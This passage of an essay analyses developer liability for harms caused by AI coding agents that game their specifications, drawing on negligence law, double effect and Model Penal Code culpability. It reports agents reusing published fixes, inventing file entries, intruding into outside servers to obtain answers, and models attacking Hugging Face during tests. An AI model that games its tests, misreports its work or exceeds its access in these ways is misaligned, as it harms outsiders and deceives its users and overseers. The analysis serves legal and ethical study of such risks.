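Extrapolating from tests can help developers anticipate rare behaviour. A model's responses to the same query vary, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases. They used this trend to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many queries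 as they had tested. This weakens the excuse that a behaviour was too rare to show up before release. But the method doesn't forecast the damage a behaviour would cause, and a developer can rely on it only if the test queries resemble those customers will send.

Most gaming damages nothing outside the task. An agent that copies a published bug fix spoils a measurement, and one that makes up an entry for an empty file misleads its user, but neither hurts an outsider. Alerts that developers take seriously are also rare. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and none set off an alert at the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, and an alert is only a reason for someone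 to investigate. The record was also a poor guide to other settings. OpenAI released these figures a few months before its models attacked Hugging Face while taking tests.

Even at the same gaming rate, the example's conclusion depends heavily on this second number. If only 1 gamed session in a million did serious harm, the chance of any harm in a million sessions would be about 2 percent. If 1 in 1,000 did, the developer could expect 20 harms and be practically certain of at least one.

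The developer also has some control over how often gaming leads to harm. An agent with no network connection can't break into anyone's server, however often it games its tests. A developer that knows only its agent's gaming rate doesn't know the harm rate, but it does know what access it has given the agent, which is often a better clue to the harm rate than the gaming rate is.

### How to describe the harm

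Suppose one of the expected harms occurs, and an agent breaks into another company's computers to find the answer to its task. How likely this was depends on how specifically the event is described. For example, assume that half of the serious harms are intrusions into other companies' computers, and that 10,000 companies are equally exposed.

| Description of the event | Expected number in a million sessions | Chance of at least one |
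|---|---|---|
| Some gaming | 20,000 | Practically 100% |
| Serious harm to some outsider | 2 | 86% |
| An intrusion into some other company's computers | 1 | 63% |
| An intrusion into this company's computers | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

This intrusion, by this route and on this day, would be even less likely. Every row accurately describes the same event. Abungu (2026) points out in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that the injured party in a lawsuit will describe the risk in general terms, while the defendant will focus on the particular chain of events.

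The broadest and narrowest descriptions in the table are both unhelpful. Someone who foresees gaming has not necessarily foreseen harm, since most gaming is harmless. And hardly anyone foresees an accident in all its detail, so by the narrowest description a developer would almost never have foreseen the harm. A sensible test is whether a more precise description would have changed what a careful developer did. A developer that expects an intrusion into some other company's computers can restrict the agent's network access, withhold passwords and watch outgoing traffic. Knowing which company was at risk would add little, except that the developer could warn it.

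The choice of sessions raises the same difficulty. Suppose that all the serious harms come from the 1 percent of sessions in which the agent has open network access and a task that it can't finish honestly. Each of those sessions carries a risk of 2 in 10,000, and the rest carry none. The total over a million sessions has not changed, but a developer that knows which sessions are dangerous and allows one anyway is taking a risk a hundred times the average.

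### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Abungu writes about negligence in civil law, which allows people to recover damages when someone's failure to take reasonable care injures them. American courts consider foreseeability in deciding up to three questions in such a case: whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury. The judge decides the first question, and a jury usually decides the other two.

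When deciding breach, the law already describes dangers broadly. Abungu uses an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. To connect the breach to the injury, juries ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, but a claim can still fail if the chain of events was too unexpected.

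Abungu identifies duty as the problem. If an agent that schedules a hospital's operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list and the patient dies, the developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated this exact failure. In states such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts before recognising a duty, the developer might win on that argument before a jury heard the case. Abungu proposes that judges should instead treat a whole category as foreseeable, namely any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed.

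The justification is that developers choose the unpredictability. They use large neural networks because these perform better than simpler systems that people can interpret. With reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and leave the system to find its own ways of earning it. Abungu argues that a developer who makes that choice should not escape liability just because the system did something unpredictable. The argument fits specification gaming very well, since the same freedom that lets a system find unexpected solutions also lets it find exploits.

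Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, writing about negligence in general, give the best reply. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harms is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu finds this fairly persuasive but incomplete, because foreseeability would still matter when the jury considered breach and causation, compensating victims is a goal in its own right, and the prospect of liability may encourage general precautions such as more transparent models.

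General precautions seem the most effective of these answers. A developer that restricts an agent's network access can prevent harm from exploits that nobody foresaw. Esper and Keating's objection still applies where no general precaution would have helped, or where the only one available was not to release the agent.

Abungu's proposal would weaken the side-effect defense less than it might appear to. It covers only personal injury, so it would not help a company whose servers an agent had damaged. The judge would let qualifying victims' claims go to the jury, but the developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction include almost everything that can go wrong with an agent, so "foreseeable" in this sense hardly distinguishes a careless developer from a careful one.

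### Loose scoring and misgeneralized goals

A developer can usually describe a likely exploit more precisely than a likely wrong goal. Anyone who read METR's scoring program for the fast-code task with gaming in mind could have predicted that some agent would eventually take the precomputed answer. They might not have guessed how, but they would have known to protect that answer. Similarly, if the solutions to a benchmark are on the public web, a developer can expect an agent with web access to look for them there.

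With goal misgeneralization, the developer may have nothing comparable to inspect, because the reward can be correct, as it was in CoinRun. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane retells a similar case of an image classifier that appeared to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snowy backgrounds. Its makers could have expected it to rely on something other than the animal. To predict that it would rely on snow, they would have had to notice what the photographs had in common, and a large collection may have thousands of such regularities.

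How the harm is described matters more for misgeneralization than for gaming. Under Abungu's broad category, harm from either failure is foreseeable as misalignment. If the description is narrow enough to name the behaviour, gaming is often still foreseeable, but a misgeneralized goal seldom is. The developer also couldn't start the calculation in the running example without a measured rate of misgeneralization.

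Still, a developer can often tell where a misgeneralized goal is likely to appear, because the danger is greatest in conditions unlike those of training. It can limit what the system does in those conditions, or monitor it more closely, without knowing what the goal is. The developer may be right that nobody could have predicted the goal, but that doesn't explain why it gave the system so much freedom in a setting where the system had never been tested.

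### Whose knowledge fixes the probability

The 86 percent figure applies to a developer that knows all the numbers in the example. Another developer might have measured nothing, or convinced itself that its agent was harmless. American courts often say in criminal cases that liability depends partly on the objective probability of harm, and Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, asks what that could mean.

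With complete information, every probability becomes 0 or 1, so the probability of a harm cannot mean its probability given all the facts. In *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a man put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, aimed it at his friend and pulled the trigger three times, killing him. The court put the probability of that outcome at at least 60 percent. But the bullet was in the third chamber, so the first two pulls could not have killed anyone and the third was bound to.

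Johnson would have the judge or jury work out how probable the harm was, given the facts that the defendant actually knew. The phrase "the circumstances known to him" appears in the definitions of recklessness and negligence in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on, and Johnson traces it to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Johnson rejects using the defendant's own estimate of the probability, because that would let careless optimists set their own standard. Johnson also rejects using the estimate a reasonable person would have made from their own knowledge, because there is no principled way to decide what such a person knows about, say, an unusual breed of dog.

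Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs mauled a neighbour to death, said she had no idea the dog would do anything like that. But she knew of a vet's warning and of about thirty incidents in which the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. On Johnson's account, those facts determine how probable the harm was, regardless of what she concluded from them. Similarly, a developer that knows its agent's exploit rate and has given the agent open network access does not reduce the probability of harm by feeling confident.

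The calculation leaves out false beliefs but includes the evidence for them. Johnson imagines a mother who leaves a gun within reach of her children because she has good reason to think it doesn't work. She is wrong, so her belief doesn't count. The rust on the gun and her husband's failed attempts to fire it do count, and they make an accident look unlikely. If a developer wrongly believed its test environment was sealed, the checks it had carried out would likewise count, but the belief would not.

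A developer who never tested an agent raises the same problem as a doctor Johnson discusses, who killed a patient by keeping her in kerosene-soaked flannels for three days and denied knowing that kerosene was poisonous. If the doctor really knew almost nothing about kerosene, then in Johnson's view his failure to look it up would bear on whether he was justified in going ahead when he could have consulted a medical book. It would not raise the probability of harm.

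Johnson adds that the 60 percent in *Malone* is misleading unless the man had committed himself in advance to all three pulls. Otherwise there were three separate acts, with risks of 20, 25 and 33 percent. A product release falls between these two cases. It resembles a commitment to a million sessions, because nobody at the developer makes a fresh decision before each one, but the developer can withdraw the agent at any time. If half the sessions pass without incident and the developer lets the rest go ahead, that decision carries a 63 percent chance of at least one serious harm, assuming that q really is 2 in a million.

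Johnson's reading of the code is not settled. The code's official commentary describes the test differently, and Johnson found that only Massachusetts courts were using Holmes's formula directly. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan hold that objective risk is an illusion and that only the defendant's own estimate should matter. On their view, an honestly overconfident developer would have a much better defense. Johnson's view seems more workable for companies, because it is easier to prove what a company's tests showed than what the company sincerely expected.

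### Foreseeable and foreseen

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would expect it, and foreseen if the developer actually did. Johnson's approach makes the difference easy to see. A developer might know its exploit rate, the share of gamed sessions that do serious harm and its number of customers, yet never multiply them. A jury could do so and arrive at 86 percent, which would make the harm foreseeable even though nobody at the company had foreseen it.

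Conversely, an engineer might foresee a harm that was not foreseeable, by predicting a particular exploit on a hunch that no reasonable colleague would have shared.

Much also depends on whether the reasonable person is placed in the developer's position or the user's. Rane argues that developers know to expect unexpected behavior from their systems, whereas ordinary users do not. People tend to assume that software that sounds human will behave as a human would. In one of Rane's examples, Anthropic's model Claude was in charge of stocking an office vending machine and filled it with cubes of tungsten metal. No human shopkeeper would do that, so a user who thought of Claude as a colleague would have no reason to expect it. Anthropic had reason to expect odd purchases, though little reason to expect tungsten cubes in particular. A developer therefore can't show that a harm was unforeseeable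 by pointing out that it surprised everyone else.

Rane also argues that what a developer can foresee about a particular system depends on how thoroughly it has tested that system, and that developers currently have little incentive to be thorough. An exploit rate in a developer's files is good evidence that further gaming was foreseeable. Showing that an intrusion was also foreseeable requires other evidence, such as a record that the agent had already reached computers outside its test environment. If different teams held these two records, the company may have had all the information it needed to foresee the intrusion without anyone there foreseeing it.

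## What double effect says about harms that are only probable

Suppose the developer knows that its agent will game its specification in some sessions, calculates that it should expect about two serious harms to outsiders in a million sessions, and releases the agent anyway.

This developer can't say that the harm surprised it, but it can still say that it never aimed at the harm. The doctrine of double effect gives this claim moral weight. However, the doctrine applies to side effects that a person foresees, so a developer that invokes it admits that it foresaw the harm, at least as a risk.

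### The four conditions

The doctrine is usually traced to the 13th-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of the *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas observes that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Someone who fights off an attacker might both save his own life and kill the attacker. Aquinas permits the killing if the defender intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs.

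Later Catholic writers turned the idea into four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives in two traditional versions. In plain terms, a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if:

1. the act is good in itself, or at least not wrong;
2. he intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not his means of producing the good one;
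4. the good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The standard illustration compares two wartime bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the bombs will also kill nearby civilians. Many people think terror bombing is wrong and tactical bombing can be permissible, even if both bombers are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians, because the terror bomber's plan requires the civilians to die and the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if they had all left town.

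The traditional doctrine absolutely forbids killing an innocent person as a means. In a milder, secular version, a benefit large enough to justify a harm as a side effect may be too small to justify the same harm as a means. The milder version fits a developer's case better because most of the harms at issue are damaged computers and lost data, not deaths.

Aquinas may have been stricter than the doctrine that grew out of his passage on self-defence. The person who dies in that example is an attacker, and Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas's wider account rules out foreseeably causing the death of innocent people, whether or not anyone intends it.

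### Applying the conditions to a developer

Releasing a coding agent is not wrong in itself, though it could be wrong for a separate reason, for example if the developer had promised its customers not to release the agent before a certain test. The developer also doesn't intend the harm, since it doesn't want the gaming.

A harm can be a means for the agent without being a means for the developer. If an agent breaks into another company's server to find the answer to its task, the break-in is how the agent gets a high score. But double effect tests the developer's plan, and the break-in is not part of that plan.

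People sometimes intend a risk without intending the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The surgeon doesn't intend the patient's death but does intend to expose the patient to a risk of death, because the risky operation is the means of rescue. A developer of coding agents, by contrast, usually gains nothing it wants by exposing outsiders to risk, since it could still sell its agents if every outsider's computers were invulnerable.

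That leaves proportionality, which is the only one of the four conditions that depends on how likely the harm is.

### Why probability does not change the aim

The tactical bomber is certain to kill civilians but doesn't aim at their deaths. If certainty doesn't turn a side effect into an aim, an 86 percent chance doesn't either. Likewise, an assassin who fires from so far away that he has only a 1 percent chance of hitting his victim is still trying to kill him.

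What makes a result an aim, or a means to one, is the part it plays in the person's plan. A terror bomber who kills nobody has failed and has a reason to send another plane. A developer whose agent completes a million sessions without hurting anyone has no reason to do anything differently. This is as true of an agent that was practically certain to hurt somebody as of one that was very unlikely to. (Criminal law treats practically certain results more severely than mere risks, but it does so by asking about knowledge as well as purpose.)

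A high probability of harm can still be evidence that the harm was intended. If someone does something that is nearly certain to cause serious harm and brings almost no benefit, observers will reasonably suspect that he wanted the harm. There is little reason to suspect this of a designer who releases a useful product, because the benefit already explains the release.

No exploit rate therefore refutes a developer's claim not to have aimed at the harm. A developer that expects 20 serious harms can make that claim as truthfully as one that expects almost none, so we learn very little from it about a particular release.

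### Proportionality

The difference between those two developers shows up when they have to justify the harm. Suppose that a serious harm costs its victim $5 million on average and that each session is worth $50 to the customer and the developer together. These figures are invented, like those in the running example. The expected harm per session is the probability of harm multiplied by its cost:

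0.000002 × $5,000,000 = $10.

The benefit is five times the expected harm, so the release looks proportionate. If 1 gamed session in 1,000 did serious harm, instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $100 per session and the release would fail the test, even though the developer's aims would be the same.

Proportionality depends on the expected harm, not on the chance that at least one harm occurs. When the whole risk comes from a 1 in 10 chance that the model is flawed, the chance of any serious harm is about 10 percent instead of 86, but the expected harm is still $10 per session. The lower chance therefore doesn't reduce the justification a developer needs. The developer might even need more, since the 20 harms from a flawed model may be harder to repair than two.

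Catholic moralists consider more than the size of the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a traditional list of five considerations, including how certain the bad effect is, how close it is to the act, and how strongly the person is obliged to prevent it. A developer can argue that harm from gaming is remote, because a customer's task and the agent's own behaviour come between the release and the damage. But the developer's obligation to prevent the harm is unusually strong, because it built the agent and decided how to train it.

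Critics of double effect, such as the philosophers Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre, object that the proportionality condition is too vague and that more specific moral principles actually determine whether a harm is permissible. The example with the $50 and the $10 supports their objection. The customer and the developer share the benefit, while the outsider bears the harm. A customer who knows the agent's exploit rate can decide whether to accept the risk, but nobody asked the outsider. Subtracting the $10 from the $50 leaves out both who bears the harm and whether they accepted the risk, and the doctrine's four conditions don't specify how much either fact matters.

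### Accepting a cost to reduce the harm

The political theorist Michael Walzer thought the traditional conditions were too lenient. A soldier can easily avoid intending civilian deaths because he is focused on the enemy. Walzer therefore required the person not only to aim solely at the good effect, but also to try to reduce the foreseen harm as far as possible and accept sacrifices to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as convincing and says that any plausible version of double effect includes a duty to minimise harm.

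Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose unit was clearing a village by throwing bombs into cellars. Some cellars held German soldiers and others held French families. Richards shouted a warning before throwing, which gave any Germans inside a chance to come out firing. In one cellar, a young woman answered just as he was about to pull the pin. Throwing the bombs without warning would have satisfied the four traditional conditions, since Richards had a legitimate military aim and civilian deaths were neither his goal nor a means to it. Walzer still thinks Richards was right to shout, and that it was no more than his duty.

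The requirement goes further than weighing costs against benefits. Suppose the developer could restrict its agent's network access, cutting the risk of serious harm by 90 percent but making each session $12 less useful. Expected harm would fall from $10 to $1. A pure cost-benefit test would reject the precaution because it costs more than the $9 of harm it prevents. Walzer's test would probably demand it, because the $12 would fall on the people who benefit from the agent, the $9 would otherwise fall on strangers, and a session would still be worth $38.

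Walzer says soldiers need not take risks that would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. By analogy, a developer would not have to adopt a precaution that made the agent useless, but the developer would then have to ask whether releasing the agent without that precaution was proportionate. Walzer admits that it is hard to say exactly how much a person must sacrifice.

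A company should expect less leeway than a soldier. Walzer compares the soldier's duty with that of a gas company working on the pipes under a street. Residents have a right to very strict safety standards, which the company may relax only in an emergency, such as the danger of an explosion nearby. Wanting to release an agent before a competitor does is not that kind of emergency. For the developer, Walzer's requirement could mean a later release, fewer permissions for the agent, or a lower benchmark score.

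Aquinas already has much the same idea. In the article after the one on self-defence, he considers people who kill by accident. He writes that someone whose lawful occupation leads to a death is not guilty if they took due care, but is guilty if they neglected it. That rule covers a misgeneralized goal that nobody foresaw, where there is no foreseen harm for double effect to justify.

### When a developer welcomes the gaming

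So far the developer has not wanted its agent to game anything, but a published score can give it a reason to want that. A developer that found its own agent looking up known repairs, as Jain found Claude Opus 4.8 doing, might decide that gaming would help its business.

Continuing to use a system that games is weak evidence that the developer welcomes the gaming, because the problem may be hard to fix or the fix may make the agent worse at honest work. The developer's response to an easy fix is stronger evidence. A company that merely tolerates gaming will close an easy loophole, or at least publish the model's score with the loophole closed, as Cursor did for its own model. One that wants the gaming will leave the loophole open. It might also choose the version of a model that games most, knowing that this is why it scores highest, which makes little sense unless the gaming serves the company's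 aims.

A developer that wants the gaming doesn't necessarily intend every harm the gaming causes. It may want the inflated score and sincerely regret the damaged server. But some harms are too closely tied to the benefit to count as side effects. An inflated score attracts customers only if they believe it reflects the agent's ability, so a developer that relies on the score to attract them can't call their false belief a side effect.

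Other cases raise what philosophers call the problem of closeness, the difficulty of separating a side effect of someone's means from the means themselves. Suppose that an agent gets its answers by taking them from another company's server, and that its developer knows this and counts on the resulting score. The developer can't defend the intrusion as incidental to getting the answers, because taking them is the intrusion. If the agent also crashed the server, the crash would be a side effect, because the answers would be just as useful if the server had kept running. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found a clear general solution, so there will be harder cases between these two.

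Accepting a harm still differs in practice from aiming at it. A developer that accepts gaming as a side effect will reduce it if someone offers a cheaper fix or raises the penalty, while one that depends on gaming has a reason to look for another loophole when somebody closes the first. A developer that is indifferent, and won't adopt even a free fix, does not aim at the harm either. But it still fails the doctrine's test, because one traditional version explicitly requires a person to achieve the good effect without the bad one if possible.

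### Whether the aim matters at all

Some philosophers reject double effect's distinction between intended and foreseen harm. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, proposed that for exact moral or legal discussion "intention" should include every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He argued that nobody can escape responsibility for a foreseen bad consequence by pleading that he did not desire it. On this view, a man who commits perjury to save his father has a good motive but a wrong intention.

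This definition gives odd results in the running example. The developer would have intended serious harm to some outsider, which had an 86 percent chance of happening, and probably an intrusion into some other company's computers, which had a 63 percent chance. But it would not have intended an intrusion into the particular company that its agent broke into, because the chance of that was 0.01 percent. If the risk came instead from a possible flaw in the model, the chance of any serious harm would be 10 percent, and the developer would not have intended any, even though the expected number of harms was the same. The definition is a poor account of what the developer was trying to do, because it makes intention depend on the number of sessions and on how the victim is described.

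Sidgwick could reply that the proposal was about responsibility and that the word hardly matters. Defenders of double effect largely agree with him about responsibility. Calling a harm a side effect doesn't show that the person who caused it wasn't responsible, or that causing it was permissible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor could not justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying he intended only to relieve the pain.

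T. M. Scanlon objects instead that a person's intention does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. It shows only what was wrong with the person's reasoning. Judith Jarvis Thomson illustrated a similar point with a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. He needs an answer based on facts about the factory, the hospital and the war, and it would be strange to tell him that it depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs.

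Two companies might release identical agents with identical precautions, one secretly hoping that its agent will disable a competitor's servers and the other hoping that nobody will be harmed. On Scanlon's view, either both releases are permissible or neither is, although the first company has reasoned badly. If he is right, the side-effect defense loses some of its value even when it is true. The milder version of double effect lets a developer justify a harm with a smaller benefit if it doesn't aim at the harm, but Scanlon's view does not.

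Kamm, in *Failures of Just War Theory*, also rejects the doctrine's ban on intending harm and describes cases in which even terror bombing would be permissible. But this is of little use to a developer whose defense is that it did not intend the harm.

Warren Quinn defended a revised version of double effect that distinguishes direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, someone deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose through their involvement. In indirect agency, the victims play no such part. Quinn held that direct agency needs a larger benefit to justify it. Terror bombing is direct agency because the bomber uses the civilians for his purpose, while tactical bombing is indirect because the bomber has no use for them.

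Quinn's version partly answers Thomson. The pilot doesn't have to examine his feelings, because the difference lies in whether his plan requires civilian deaths. If it does, he also has reason to aim for the crowded part of town and to give no warning. The answer is weaker when two plans lead to exactly the same conduct, as they do for the two companies with identical agents. Scanlon's view seems more persuasive in such cases.

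Most outsiders that an agent harms play no part in the developer's plans, so Quinn would count the harm as indirect. But a developer that released an unreliable agent to the public to learn from what the agent broke would be using people as unwitting testers. It would need a much better reason than a developer that had merely failed to find every fault.

For an ordinary release, however, the developer has to show that the benefit justified the risk, whichever philosopher is right. The philosophers disagree about how large the benefit must be and whether a developer with a bad aim has committed a further wrong.

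### How people hear the claim

Most people do not share philosophers' reluctance to call a side effect intentional. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about the chairman of a company. In the version half of them read, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The other half read a version in which the program would help the environment.

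Eighty-two percent of those who read about harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 percent of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both versions. In a second experiment, about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire, the figures were 77 and 30 percent. Across both experiments, people assigned much more blame for the harm (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) than praise for the help (1.4).

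The result has held up well in large studies. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people and found a somewhat larger effect. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) used a German translation with a random sample of 2,295 people and found a still larger gap, with 90.5 percent calling the harm intentional and 7.5 percent saying the same of the help. Managers were even more likely than other people to say that the chairman had done the harm intentionally. At least one study failed to replicate the result. *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* (Rasouli Manesh) did not find the pattern among 416 Iranian students, but it had only 26 students for each of its 16 scenarios.

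When people say the chairman did harm intentionally, most of them apparently mean it, and aren't just using the word because they have no other way to condemn him. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled* by asking 67 people to rank four statements about him. Two of the statements blamed him for knowingly doing harm, but one added that he did it intentionally and the other denied this. Of the participants, 52 percent ranked the statement that called the harm intentional first, while 21 percent preferred the one that denied it.

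These findings don't settle what intention is. Knobe warns that ordinary language is not the final authority, and people may call an outcome intentional even when the person who caused it wasn't trying to bring it about. But the findings do raise a difficulty for double effect. If people call a harm intended because they already disapprove of it, they can't then use the intention to explain why it was wrong.

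The distinction between means and side effects seems to influence ordinary moral judgement. Klein and colleagues also asked about a runaway train, and about 71 percent of people would allow someone to divert it so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 17 percent would allow someone to push a man in front of it to save the five. In another pair of scenarios that contrasted a side effect with a means, the figures were much closer, at 64 and 53 percent, so the distinction seems to have less influence than the first pair suggests.

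A jury may therefore be less receptive to the side-effect defense than a philosopher would be. *The Misjudgment of Criminal Responsibility* reports that mock jurors chose the most blameworthy state of mind in a surprisingly high percentage of cases. A developer that says it knew about the gaming but only wanted to ship a good product will sound a little like the chairman, who announced that he didn't care after the vice-president told him the program would do harm. A developer that foresaw only a risk of harm, and spent money to reduce it, can offer a more persuasive defense.

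Winning the argument about intention might not help a designer much. In the German survey, Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that even people who said the chairman had not intentionally harmed the environment rated his blame at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6.

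## Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence applied to a developer

Double effect distinguishes only between intended and foreseen harm, while American criminal law commonly uses four grades of fault, three of which apply to people who did not want the harm. A developer who proves that it never aimed at a harm therefore escapes only the highest grade, purpose.

These four states of mind come from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962. The Code has no legal force until a state adopts it, usually with changes. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for example, lists the same four. Scott England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose provisions on fault show the Code's influence. Federal criminal law has no such general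 definitions, as Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) point out in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, so federal courts determine the required state of mind statute by statute.

### The four grades

Under the Code, the prosecution has to prove fault for each part of an offense: the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. For a developer, the conduct is releasing the agent, the circumstances include facts such as the agent's open network access, and the result is the harm. A developer will usually know all about its conduct and the circumstances, so the argument will be about the result. For results, the definitions are as follows:

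- A person acts with purpose if causing the result is their conscious aim.
- A person acts with knowledge if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause the result.
- A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, and disregarding it is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation.
- A person is negligent if they should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and failing to notice it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

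Shen and colleagues illustrate the difference between knowledge and recklessness with a hunter who only wants to hit a bird. He is reckless if he fires over someone's head at the bird and kills the person, but he kills knowingly if he fires through the person to hit the bird.

Proof of a higher grade of culpability also satisfies any lower one. A prosecutor who charges an offense that requires recklessness can still win if the evidence shows that the defendant was practically certain the harm would occur.

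### The running example, grade by grade

The developer in the running example calculates an 86 percent chance of at least one serious harm in a million sessions and releases the agent anyway.

The developer did not act with purpose, because it did not aim to harm outsiders. A developer that wanted its agent to take benchmark answers from another company's server would have acted with purpose. Wanting this only when the agent could not find the answers elsewhere would not be a defense, since under the Code a conditional purpose normally still counts as a purpose.

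Whether the developer acted with knowledge depends on what "practically certain" means. The Code gives no number, and Shen and colleagues note that the phrase could mean close to 100 percent, 90 percent or something else. On the most natural reading, an 86 percent chance falls short. If 1 gamed session in 1,000 did serious harm, instead of 1 in 10,000, the developer would be practically certain of at least one serious harm. But that would prove knowledge only if a court treated the whole release as the conduct, rather than each session separately, and lawyers disagree about whether it should.

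Recklessness fits much better, because the developer was aware of the risk and went ahead, which is what it means to consciously disregard a risk. This is true even if the developer hoped for the best or regretted the harm afterwards.

The risk must also be substantial, though the harm need not be more likely than not. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) quotes the Colorado Supreme Court's explanation in *People v. Hall*, a case about a skier who killed another in a collision. Pointing a revolver with one loaded chamber at someone's head and pulling the trigger creates a substantial risk of death, even though the odds are only one in six, because the possible harm is so great. A high chance of very minor harm probably isn't substantial. By this standard, an 86 percent chance of serious damage to a company's computers probably is substantial. A risk of 2 in a million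 in one session probably isn't, at least for damaged computers, so the prosecution would again want the court to consider the whole release.

Whether the risk was also unjustifiable depends on what the developer and its customers stood to gain and what reducing the danger would have required. Under the Code's official commentary, a surgeon whose operation is very likely to kill the patient isn't reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. According to the same commentary, a less substantial risk might be enough for recklessness if the person has no pretense of a justification.

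The jury then has to decide whether disregarding the risk was a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. The drafters left this judgement to the jury because they admitted they could not define how bad the conduct must be without begging the question. A developer that restricted network access, monitored the agent and released it gradually has a good argument that its conduct was not a gross deviation, even if its estimate of the risk was alarming. The argument is weak if the developer turned down a cheap precaution to keep a launch date.

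Negligence applies to a developer that did not notice the risk, perhaps because nobody at the company worked out the chance of harm from its figures, or because it never tested for gaming. If nobody was aware of the risk, the company did not consciously disregard it. A jury could still find that it should have noticed, given how widely researchers have reported gaming. But the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is more than the ordinary carelessness that suffices in a civil suit. It would be hard to call skipping a test a gross deviation if most competitors also skip it.

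An honest mistake can reduce a developer's level of culpability. If its engineers sincerely believed that the agent could not reach the internet, they were not aware of a risk that it would damage other companies' computers. That belief defeats a charge based on knowledge and probably one based on recklessness. But if the belief was grossly careless because nobody had checked it, the developer was still negligent.

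### What the evidence would prove

An exploit rate alone proves only that the developer was aware of gaming, so the prosecution would need other records to prove the remaining elements.

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Messages planning for the agent to take answers from another company's server | Purpose, as to the intrusion | Purpose, as to any further damage |
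| A measured exploit rate of 2 percent | Awareness that the agent games | Awareness that gaming could hurt outsiders |
| A test log showing that the agent reached outside computers | Awareness of a risk to outsiders | How large the risk was |
| An internal forecast of an 86 percent chance of serious harm | Awareness of a substantial risk | Whether the risk was justified |
| An internal forecast of 20 serious harms | Knowledge, if the whole release counts as the conduct | Whether it does |
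| A rejected proposal to restrict network access at little cost | An unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation | Awareness, if the proposal did not explain the danger |
| Published studies of gaming and other developers' routine tests | That the developer should have noticed the risk | Whether it did notice |

The Code defines "person" to include a corporation where relevant, so all four grades can apply to a company, though a company's awareness is harder to determine than one person's.

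### Recklessness needs an offense

Recklessness and negligence are states of mind that help define particular offenses, but neither is a crime by itself. A prosecutor who can prove that a developer consciously took a serious risk still has to identify an offense that covers what happened.

If somebody died, the obvious charges under the Code would be manslaughter, for a reckless killing, and negligent homicide, for a negligent one. Both require the developer's fault to relate to death, but the 86 percent figure covers every kind of serious harm. If 1 serious harm in 100 kills someone, the expected number of deaths in a million sessions is 0.02, and the chance of at least one is about 2 percent. That could still be a substantial risk, since a death is much worse than a damaged server, but it is far from the practical certainty that knowledge requires.

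If nobody was hurt, a prosecutor could still consider reckless endangerment, which requires only conduct that puts or may put another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury. An agent that schedules a hospital's operations could create that danger, but one that corrupts a retailer's sales records almost certainly could not.

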